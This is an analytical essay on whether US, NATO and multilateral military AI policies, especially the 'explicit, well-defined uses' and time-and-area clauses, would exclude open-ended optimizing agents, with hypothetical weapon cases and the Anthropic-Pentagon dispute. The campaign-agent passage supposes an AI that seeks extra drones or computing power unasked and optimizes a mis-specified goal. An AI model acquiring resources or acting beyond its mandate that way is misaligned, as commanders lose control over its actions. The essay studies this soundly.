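# Do military AI policies rule out open-ended optimizing agents? Predictability and defined-use requirements in US, NATO and multilateral texts

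## The three policy texts and the kind of agent in question

Military AI policy determines which AI systems armed forces may build, how they must test them and who may use them. No treaty deals specifically with AI in weapons, and in the United States and allied countries most of the rules are policies that governments set for themselves. Three texts matter most: a US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, NATO's list of principles for its members' use of AI, and a political declaration that the United States launched and dozens of other states have endorsed. Each contains some version of the requirement that military AI have "explicit, well-defined uses". Defence companies have begun to advertise AI agents that receive a broad goal and work out for themselves how to reach it, and such agents do not easily fit that requirement. Whether the texts would keep them out of military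 service depends on what the texts limit, so this section describes the texts, the official weapon categories and the notion of an optimizing agent.

### The texts

The directive is the oldest of the three texts. The Department of Defense (2012) issued it as Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 and amended it in May 2017. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original. The present version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary. It applies to the department's own organisations, namely the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies. It covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing and use in the field.

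The reissue changed relatively little despite a decade of progress in AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists among the reasons for it changes in the department and in the world, as well as a routine requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it prohibited no particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Because the directive bans no type of weapon, it does not ban open-ended agents as such, and could exclude them only through conditions that they could not meet.

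Some of those conditions come from the department's AI Ethical Principles of February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Since 2023 the directive has required AI in weapons to be consistent with these principles. The phrase about well-defined uses comes from the reliability principle.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's two-stage review in the present tense on 23 September, and no report of an update had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 version is the one to read.

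Allied defence ministers adopted NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy, and the revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six. The principles are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Each except lawfulness has a close counterpart among the five American principles. NATO's principles are addressed to member governments and the alliance's own bodies, and they cover all military AI, including drones and software for planning supply convoys.

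Any state can endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US government launched it in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and the State Department issued a revised text on 9 November of that year. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the latest count in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which was updated in March 2026. Like the NATO principles, the Declaration covers military AI in general. The directive is much more detailed than either, but it covers only weapons.

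### How the directive sorts weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a single object or a specific group for engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the earlier definition said "human operator" and the new one drops "human", though the glossary still defines an operator as a person. This definition matters when one AI system gives targets to another. Under the 2023 wording, the system that assigns the targets cannot count as an operator, however closely it supervises the weapon.

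A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may still search for potential targets, track and identify them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and home in, as long as a person decides what to attack. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, where crews rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

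An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets without further input, but is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In more familiar terms, which the Congressional Research Service also uses, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", an operator-supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one leaves the human "out of the loop".

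Whether a person or the weapon selects the targets depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular formation of enemy tanks, a particular flight of aircraft and a particular flotilla. It excludes a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack "tanks" rather than "that column" therefore leaves the selection to the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats the status of broad classes as less settled, but raises a harder case that the glossary does leave open. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters for cover before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, it is unclear whether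 a person selected those tanks, because the operator chose the group but the drones have to decide which vehicles belong to it.

The definitions also use different criteria. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A single machine may be capable of more than it is intended to do. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission cycle alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final call on each engagement. Under that procedure, a drone with the capabilities of an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of settings or orders could move it into the other category without any change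 to the airframe.

All these categories depend on the part a person plays in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the system is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and dives onto enemy radars, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although its task is simple. A far more capable planner might leave the choice of every target to a human officer, and the missiles that carried out its plans would remain semi-autonomous. The categories also do not depend on the system's goal or on whether there is any result at which it would stop. Those are the features that make an agent open-ended, so describing them requires other terms.

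### Maximizers, satisficers and three kinds of limit

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them based on what it observes. An optimizing agent scores the actions open to it and uses the scores to choose among them. Optimization in this broad sense is common in weapons. For example, a gun's fire-control computer optimizes when it calculates the angle most likely to produce a hit. The range of options a system can choose from and the point at which it has done enough matter more than whether it optimizes.

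Decision theorists distinguish two rules of choice. Let *A* be the set of actions available to the agent, *S* the score of an outcome, and E[*S* | *a*] the average score expected if the agent takes action *a*.

- A maximizer picks the action in *A* for which E[*S* | *a*] is highest.
- A satisficer accepts any action in *A* for which E[*S* | *a*] ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold that someone has set in advance.

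Suppose an officer asks a planning system to reduce the number of supply trucks that reach the front tonight, and the system scores each plan by the number of trucks stopped. Cratering a road should stop 40, cratering the road and jamming the drivers' radios should stop 55, and destroying a bridge that a nearby town also depends on should stop 70. A maximizer chooses the bridge. A satisficer with a threshold of 40 may choose any of the three plans, and in practice its choice will depend on something outside the rule, such as which plan it examines first.

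The satisficer is less safe than its name may suggest. It has no reason to prefer the bridge plan, but it also has no reason to avoid it, because the town is not part of the score. If the threshold is raised to 60, only the bridge plan qualifies, and the two rules select the same plan. A modest threshold reduces the pressure towards extreme actions but does not forbid them. Satisficing by itself also does not give an agent a stopping point. A system that stops 40 trucks every night for as long as the war lasts meets its threshold each night but never finishes.

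Conversely, a maximizer may have a task that does finish. If the score is 1 when an incoming missile is destroyed and 0 when it gets through, the expected score is the probability of a kill. If one burst of fire gives 0.95 and two give 0.99, the maximizer fires twice, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept one burst. Even with a closed task, there is nearly always a little more certainty to gain. A gun that can only fire would use some extra ammunition to gain it, but a system with many more means at its disposal could take much more far-reaching actions to gain the last percentage point.

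It follows that "limiting an AI system" can refer to at least three different things.

A rule may limit where and when people use the system, for example to one stretch of sea or a single night. Such a rule leaves open what the system does within those limits.

A rule may limit the means by removing actions from *A*. If the planning system has no access to aircraft that can destroy bridges, it cannot choose the third plan, even though that plan still scores highest.

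A rule may also limit the system's objective. It can change the score (say, by subtracting heavily for harm to the town), require the system to reach a threshold score rather than maximize it, or specify a result at which the system stops.

Strict limits on a weapon's use can have some of the same effects as a limit on its goal. A weapon confined to a small area has fewer things to act on, and one that runs for an hour has no time for a plan that takes a month. But limits on use cannot replace a limit on the goal, because an agent may stay within its permitted area and hours, use only permitted tools, and still try to get as much of some outcome as those tools allow.

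An *open-ended optimizing agent* is an AI system that tries to maximize some outcome, chooses its own intermediate steps, and has no stopping point. A *bounded agent* has a fixed task, a limited set of means, and a stopping point. Most of the interesting weapons fall somewhere between the two.

### Three test systems

Three hypothetical systems, ranging from narrow to open-ended, serve as concrete cases for testing each clause of the policy texts. None represents an actual programme.

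| | Ship gun | Swarm | Campaign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Shoot down missiles that approach the ship | Attack one class of vehicle | Reduce the enemy's ability to fight |
| Where and when | Around the ship, while the crew has it switched on | A box of 10 by 6 km, for 90 minutes | No fixed area, no end date |
| Means | One gun | 20 loitering munitions | Any system it can direct, through subtasks it sets itself |
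| Stopping point | No missile left to engage | Munitions spent or time up | None |

The ship gun is a bounded agent, and the US Navy has had automatic guns of this type since about 1980. Its radar detects an incoming missile, and the gun fires without waiting for an order because a person might be too slow. If the crew can watch and stop it, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive's categories therefore treat it as more autonomous than a guided missile aimed by a pilot, even though the gun has a very narrow purpose.

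The swarm lies in the middle. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Here a commander has approved a class of vehicle rather than a specific target group, so the munitions select the targets and the swarm is an autonomous weapon system. It is also operator-supervised if someone has a working radio link and can call the munitions off in time. Within its 60 square kilometres the swarm may divide up the search, choose the order of attack and concentrate where vehicles are thickest. It could well be a maximizer, with software designed to destroy as many vehicles as possible. But if each munition destroys at most one vehicle, the swarm can destroy no more than 20, and the task ends after an hour and a half however many it has destroyed.

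*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a similar swarm has already been used in combat. Around 2024, ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a source for the account, said that AI identified the targets within an area chosen beforehand: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer has reasons to describe a product in strong terms. But if the description is accurate, the operation had a limit on area and perhaps none on the class of target, which would make it less restricted than the imagined swarm.

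Analysts disagree about how far such weapons have come, partly because they apply different standards. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but elsewhere describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. For the paper, true autonomy means that a person gives the machine a goal, and the machine plans a route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The directive sets a much lower standard, under which a weapon only has to select and engage targets to be autonomous. The higher standard still helps show where development is heading, because it treats freedom to choose the means as the aim.

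The campaign agent has the most freedom of this kind. Its instruction doesn't specify how much damage is enough. To weaken an army, it might schedule air strikes, jam communications, redirect reconnaissance drones or spread false reports of a retreat. It would decide which of these to attempt, in what order and through which other systems. It could also find that some steps, such as obtaining more drones or computing power, help with almost any plan, even though nobody asked for them. This is the system that meets every part of the definition of an open-ended optimizing agent.

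No publicly known system matches this kind of agent yet, but parts of it are under development. Just Security reports that Scale AI, an American company, has described what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and act as teammates to human staff. These agents would propose courses of action to commanders, so a person would still decide whether to carry out a strike. CSIS looks further ahead, to software that coordinates hundreds or thousands of drones and eventually makes decisions along the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it. Today's main American system, Maven Smart System, does less. According to CSIS, it was built to assemble intelligence and support targeting, and it does not run operations in real time.

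The campaign agent does not fit the weapon categories well. Just Security finds it unclear where agentic warfare would fall among them. CSIS argues that software able to select targets and direct weapons onto them does what the definition of an autonomous weapon describes, but that officials still apply the term to the drone or missile that does the damage. CSIS says the definition should cover any agent, with or without a body, that can select and engage targets once activated.

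The glossary as written gives this argument some support. Suppose the campaign agent picks out a fuel depot and passes the coordinates to a missile battery that fires automatically. Under the glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. No person selected the depot, so the missile does not count as semi-autonomous for that strike, although it looks semi-autonomous when considered alone because it flies to a target that something else has chosen. It is harder to tell from the glossary whether the software behind the missile is itself a weapon system, because the glossary leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

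## What "explicit, well-defined uses" requires

The defined-use requirement can apply to the campaign agent even though it remains unclear whether the agent is a weapon. The directive applies the requirement to AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles extend it to non-combat software. Of all the clauses in the three texts, this one looks the hardest for an open-ended agent to meet, because the agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them beforehand.

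### From a "domain of use" to "uses"

The wording goes back to *AI Principles*, a set of recommendations published in October 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board consulted more than 100 experts during a 15-month study. Under its reliability principle, each AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and developers should test and assure its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it exists.

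Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the board's five principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, during President Trump's first term. The adopted wording, published in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the board's proposal in a few places. According to the Department of Defense, Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles as deputy secretary under President Biden. Paragraph 1.2.f of the 2023 directive reproduces them almost word for word. NATO's 2021 strategy contains a clause very similar to the one on "explicit, well-defined uses", and the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* divides that clause between two paragraphs.

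| Text | What must have a use | Description of the use | What developers must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal, 2019 | AI systems | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | Safety, security, robustness |
| Pentagon principles, 2020, and directive, 2023 | AI capabilities | "explicit, well-defined uses" | Safety, security, effectiveness |
| NATO principles, 2021 | AI applications | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Safety, security, robustness |
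| Declaration, November 2023 | Military AI capabilities | "explicit, well-defined uses" | Safety, security, effectiveness |

The change from "domain of use" to "uses" may matter most. A domain has a boundary, and the Defense Innovation Board considered that systems might cross it. Its longer supporting document called it crucial to engineer AI systems so that people can still govern them "when they move outside of their domain of use". The word "uses" suggests a list, which officials can extend one entry at a time. The department's announcement did not explain the change, and its officials may not have intended any difference in meaning.

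NATO's term "use cases" does even less to limit how a system may be used. In software design, a use case is a short account of who does what with a system and why. NATO's revised 2024 strategy lists an "increasing range of AI use cases" among the outcomes the alliance wants, so the term there is mainly a measure of how widely AI has been adopted.

The subject of the clause also changed, from systems to capabilities. A system is a whole product, whereas a capability may be a single function of it, such as recognising vehicles in video. This makes the clause easier to apply to software that does many jobs, since each job can count as a capability with its own use. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" probably matters less for weapons, because the directive separately requires their AI to be robust. Outside weapons, the change could help an optimizing agent, because effectiveness means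 achieving a purpose, which an optimizer is built to do, while robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change.

NATO's version adds that testing should include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The Declaration adds that, for AI that continues to learn after deployment, states should use monitoring or similar processes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. An earlier version of the Declaration, reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, already contained the requirement of explicit, well-defined uses. The revised version drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a nearby paragraph but keeps this requirement.

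All of these versions state that AI will or should *have* well-defined uses, but read literally, none of them limits the AI to those uses. For weapons, the directive closes most of this gap elsewhere by ordering the combatant commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. NATO's governability principle has a similar effect because it commits allies to develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions". In the Declaration, the corresponding phrase covers only how developers design and engineer the AI. A state could therefore design and test a system for one purpose, later use it for another, and still comply with the wording of that paragraph. In any case, the Declaration is a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", a description quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration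 on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

### What a developer has to do

In practice, the clause requires a developer, or the military office that runs the programme, to write down what the AI is for. Testers must then gather evidence that it is safe, secure and effective for that purpose, and repeat the work when the software, the data or the conditions change. A ship gun tested against missiles over open water would need new evidence before a crew switched it on near a busy port.

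The principles do not specify what form a statement of use must take. When the Pentagon adopted them, The Next Web complained in *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that they gave little detail on how they would apply on the battlefield. The 2023 directive leaves the detail to the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who heads the Pentagon's AI office. They must jointly formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles, and the CDAO also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

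The board's supporting document gives more detail on what a statement of use should contain. It recommends that developers record their assumptions about the operating environment, the data, the algorithm, the limits of the platform and its sensors, and the older systems the AI will have to work with. It also recommends logging who used a system and why, to limit the harm from "off-label use". The term comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the regulator never considered. Similarly, someone might take a model built to sort surveillance images and use it to propose targets.

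Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. This rule works only if the approval recorded those five things. Although the list serves a different purpose, it is the nearest that any of the three texts comes to a set of headings for a developer's description of a use.

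No text specifies how narrow a use must be. "Recognising vehicles" and "recognising one model of tank, in desert terrain, by day" both describe a use. The clause does give developers some reason to choose the narrower description, because a broad one requires more evidence. If testers want results for every combination of three vehicle types, four kinds of terrain, day and night, and clear and bad weather, they need 48 sets of trials. Adding two more vehicle types raises the number to 80. This incentive weakens if testers accept results for only part of the stated use, and the texts do not specify how much coverage is enough.

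The board acknowledged that for systems that are probabilistic, highly complex and continually learning, "defining the domain of use can be incredibly difficult". In response, it called for research and new testing standards. Neither the board nor Esper, when he adopted the principles, proposed that the Pentagon refuse to field a system whose domain of use nobody could define.

### Use statements for the three test systems

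For the three imagined systems, a developer might write statements like these:

- The ship gun destroys missiles that approach the ship, with its own ammunition, at sea, while the crew has it switched on.
- The swarm finds and destroys self-propelled howitzers inside a marked box of 10 by 6 km, with 20 loitering munitions, for up to 90 minutes after launch.
- The campaign agent plans and directs operations that reduce the enemy's ability to fight, through any system connected to it.

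None of the texts defines "explicit" or "well-defined". In ordinary usage, a use is explicit if someone has stated it rather than left it implied, and well-defined if informed people can agree on what it covers. All three statements are explicit.

The ship gun's statement is also well-defined. If a slow drone approaches instead of a missile, the crew and the testers can agree from the statement that the drone falls outside it. The swarm's statement gives the target, the area and the time but leaves more open. A careful reviewer would want to know whether the area may contain civilian lorries and whether the enemy is likely to put out decoys. The developer can add both points in a sentence or two.

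The campaign agent's statement is harder to fix. The agent might broadcast a false report of a retreat, cut the power on a line that serves both a rail depot and a hospital, or request more drones from an allied headquarters. Each step might reduce the enemy's ability to fight, so each arguably falls inside the stated use. The statement does not rule out cutting the power, though the law of war might.

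The best argument that this use is not well-defined rests on the second half of the clause, which requires that testers be able to assure safety and effectiveness *within* the use. To do that, they need situations to test and a way to tell success from failure. With the ship gun, success is a destroyed missile, and failure is a missile that gets through or a burst fired at an airliner. An enemy's ability to fight has no agreed unit of measurement. If planners chose a substitute, such as the number of supply trucks that reach the front, they would still have to estimate how many would have arrived without the agent. The agent would then optimize the substitute, which may not be what its commanders care about. The board mentioned this danger in 2019, when it listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the ways predictive systems can go wrong.

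Failure is even harder to specify. People would have to say in advance which steps are unacceptable, but the agent is valuable partly because it finds steps its users did not think of. On this argument, "reduce the enemy's ability to fight" is an aim, and it does not become a defined use until people also specify the actions and results by which to judge the system.

A good argument on the other side is that the clause requires uses to be well-defined but does not require them to be small. Campaign planning is an established military function with its own doctrine, staff posts and training courses, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy already includes a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Armed forces also judge human planning staffs without a complete definition of success. They run war games, have experienced officers grade the plans,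 and compare one staff with another. Testers could assess an agent the same way.

The board also observed that some predictive systems may have no "ground truth", meaning no known correct answer to compare an output with. It did not treat this as disqualifying, but concluded that such systems need specific and objective measures of performance, and that the necessary level of assurance depends on the stakes.

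The argument for accepting the use is persuasive for planning and much weaker for directing operations. A planning tool produces a plan that officers can read, grade and reject, so its use has a recognisable beginning and end. Once the agent also gives orders to other systems, it may respond to a real enemy with steps that no war game included. The phrase "campaign planning" covers only half of what the campaign agent does. A reviewer who reads the second half of the clause strictly would have good reason to reject the statement as written. But the texts do not require this strict reading, and a reviewer could accept the statement without contradicting their wording.

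A developer facing a strict reviewer could split the work into smaller uses, such as scheduling reconnaissance flights, assigning jammers and ranking targets, each with its own statement and tests. This helps with the parts, but not with the component that decides which parts to activate, in what order and to what end, which is where the campaign agent's freedom lies. The board wrote that where several AI systems interact, adequate testing of the whole "may in fact be impossible" because the number of possible situations is so large.

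The developer could also keep the agent as a single system and define its use more narrowly. A revised statement might confine it to one region and 30 days, give it control of only jammers and reconnaissance drones, and measure its success by the number of supply trucks that reach the front each day. That use is explicit, people can tell what falls outside it, and testers can simulate it. But the agent would still try to stop as many trucks as it could. The defined-use clause can therefore make a developer restrict how an optimizing agent is used without making the developer change what it optimizes.

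### General-purpose models

A campaign agent would probably run on a language model, which poses a further problem because developers do not build language models for any particular use. The same model can translate a manual, write code and compare plans of attack. NATO's revised strategy contrasts narrow AI, "designed to perform specific tasks", with frontier models, which it calls "multi-purpose", but it does not explain how a multi-purpose model can meet the requirement of well-defined use cases.

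The most plausible solution is to define the use for each application rather than for the model. A program that uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports and one that uses the same model to draft supply orders are separate applications, so each can have its own statement of use and its own tests. NATO's clause already refers to applications, and the American word "capabilities" can be read the same way.

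This solution works less well when users decide the purpose as they go. Through a project called GenAI.mil, the Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, plans to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff. Most of their work with these models may be harmless office work, but the only description that covers all of it is something like "general assistance", which hardly defines a use. Agents make the problem harder, since an agent can move from summarising reports to drafting orders as part of its own plan, without anyone noticing that a new use has begun.

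### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers usually sell these models with a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with them. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The memorandum was one of three on AI and data that the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In June, President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of AI that American forces depend on.

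Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came into conflict with this policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restriction. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the department's response in January and February as threats and punitive measures. In late March a US district court declared them unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction against them.

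Courts later reached different results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of its systems. In August, a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

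These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle whether the Pentagon must define the uses of what it buys. The limits Anthropic sought would not have settled that either, because they banned only two kinds of use. A campaign agent that planned operations for human officers to approve might have complied with both bans. The defined-use clause calls for a statement of what the AI is for, which a usage policy does not provide by listing what customers may not do.

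A licence for any lawful use can be compatible with a defined use, depending on which document must contain the definition. An "any lawful use" contract gives the department the supplier's permission for every lawful use. The ethical principles require the department to specify the uses it has stated and tested for a particular system, and for weapons the directive also requires commanders to stay within what testing and approval have covered. These requirements do not conflict with the contract as long as the defined uses are narrower than the full set of lawful uses. Similarly, an army may buy a truck with no conditions on what it carries and still forbid its drivers to exceed the load its engineers have tested.

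The government's best reply to the charge that it has abandoned defined uses is that contract terms are separate from the internal approval of a use. A contract records what the supplier allows, and the department's own rules determine what its forces may do. The documents partly support this reply. Hegseth's memorandum mentions neither the directive nor the ethical principles, so it repeals neither, and under Trump's June memorandum, agencies are still expected to choose AI that suits its "intended use".

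The reply fails if officials treat the contract phrase as the definition, so that *D* equals *L*. "Any lawful use" is explicit, but it sets no limits for testers to work within, since it covers both a translation tool and an agent that directs air strikes. The lawfulness of an attack may also depend on facts that nobody knows until shortly beforehand, such as how many civilians are near the target, so no one could define the limits of the use in advance. By this standard, every military AI system would have the same defined use, and the clause would exclude only what the law already forbids.

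Other parts of the January memorandum make looser definitions more likely. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum, and the CDAO is one of the two officials the directive makes responsible for turning the ethical principles into testable requirements. The memorandum also sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements such as the defined-use clause, which is department policy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that some senators are uneasy about the changes.

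The department's planned pace of model replacement could be a bigger obstacle to meeting the clause than the contract language is. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. A statement of use can stay the same when one model replaces another, but the test results apply only to the old model, and the clause requires assurance for the system's whole life. If developers release a new model every few months, testers have about a month each time to repeat the tests for every application built on it. That may be feasible for a tool that summarises documents, but for an agent that directs other systems, even the first round of testing would be difficult to finish in that time.

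## Limits on time, area and targets, and what they leave a weapon free to maximize

Developers write a statement of use long before anyone fires the weapon, but paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the directive covers what the weapon does after activation. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within limits of time and place, and to break off or consult an operator if they cannot. This clause comes closer than any other in the three texts to setting an end to a weapon's activity, so if the texts do rule out open-ended agents, they might do so here.

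### The time-and-area clause

The clause is part of a list of results that testing, training and doctrine must produce. The Department of Defense now writes that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave as the list describes, whereas in 2012 it wrote that they "will ensure" it. The newer wording is more realistic about what tests can establish but weaker, because officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

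The directive requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" but gives no figure for either. The timeframe could be four seconds or four weeks, and the area could be a harbour mouth or a province. The 2012 clause mentioned only a timeframe, so a loitering munition that flew at 100 km/h for 90 minutes could have met it anywhere within 150 km of its launcher, a circle of about 70,000 square kilometres. Under the new wording, someone must also have an area in mind, such as the imagined swarm's 60 square kilometres.

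The 2023 text adds "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" without giving examples. The phrase would cover a minimum visibility requirement, a list of places to avoid or a cap on the number of munitions. A commander could use it to limit how much a weapon destroys, but the clause does not require this.

All these limits must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so their size depends on the people who use the weapon. One commander may intend to search ten square kilometres for an hour, and another a thousand square kilometres for a week. The clause requires the weapon to stay within whichever plan applies, but it sets no maximum.

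A weapon that cannot finish within the limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. The 2012 clause required it only to "seek" that input. Read literally, the old wording let a weapon send a request and carry on if an enemy jammed the radio link and no answer came, whereas the new wording requires it to break off.

For weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before formal development that the design meets these limits. The checks required before fielding do not include this one, but the general clause still applies to the finished weapon.

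Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the rewrite, which expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The rewrite did add an area limit and the word "obtain", but these additions are consistent with that judgement because a commander can make the area as large as the operation seems to need.

### Single engagements and whole campaigns

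How much the clause restrains a weapon depends on what counts as one engagement, which the glossary does not define. Two of the glossary's other definitions suggest that an engagement is one attack on one target or group. It defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and an unintended engagement as a use of force against persons or objects. On this reading, the ship gun completes an engagement when the incoming missile breaks up, a few seconds after the gun opens fire.

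If each dive by one of the swarm's munitions is a separate engagement, the clause covers only the end of each flight, when the munition must strike its howitzer within the permitted area and time or break off. If the whole mission is a single engagement, the limits also cover the search. A cautious programme office would adopt the wider reading, but even then the limits would apply only until the mission ends.

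Limits on each engagement do not limit the campaign as a whole, because the directive has no rule for adding engagements up. Suppose the campaign agent orders 12 strikes a day, each of which takes less than an hour and stays within a circle 5 km across. After 60 days it has ordered 720 strikes, perhaps along an entire front, and every one of them has complied with the clause.

Military organisations often have aims with no end point. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission of a headquarters that the Pentagon plans to have in initial operation by October 2027. The mission includes a duty to "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which presumably means destroying equipment worth more than the drones that destroy it. Such an aim is normal for a headquarters, because its officers turn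 it into orders with an end point. If developers scored an AI agent on the cost exchange, someone would have to set end points for the agent too, but the time-and-area clause does not require anyone to do so.

### Which targets, and how many

The limits on targets come mainly from the directive's weapon categories, because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", which the Department of Defense now defines as "a discrete group of potential targets". The 2012 directive used the term without defining it.

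A discrete group has a limited number of members, so a semi-autonomous weapon has a stopping point even though no clause mentions one. If an operator selects a column of 12 tanks and launches 20 munitions, any munitions left after the twelfth tank is destroyed have nothing they may attack. The imagined swarm is limited only by its supply of munitions and time, because its target is a class of vehicle and more howitzers may drive into the box while it is searching.

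The limit on targets also depends on the group staying recognisable. If the 12 tanks scatter among 30 others of the same model, the software might match any of the 42 vehicles to the original formation. The operator's approval of 12 specific tanks then comes close to approval of any tank of that model. Just Security adds that if a swarm broke the law of war while searching for the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

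The 2023 rewrite also dropped a limit on targets. The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. Under the current directive, a drone that is meant to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it falls under the rules for autonomous weapons. A drone can lose its link without choosing its own targets. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal.

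The Department of Defense's glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition mentioned only operators when it referred to intended targets, and it covered only force "resulting in damage". A burst of gunfire that narrowly misses an airliner therefore fits the current definition but arguably did not fit the 2012 one.

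Both definitions concern what a weapon attacks rather than how many targets it attacks. If a commander intends howitzers to be targets, the fortieth howitzer is as much an intended target as the first, even if destroying six would have achieved the purpose. Destroying more valid targets than necessary counts as an unintended engagement only if it also causes unacceptable collateral damage.

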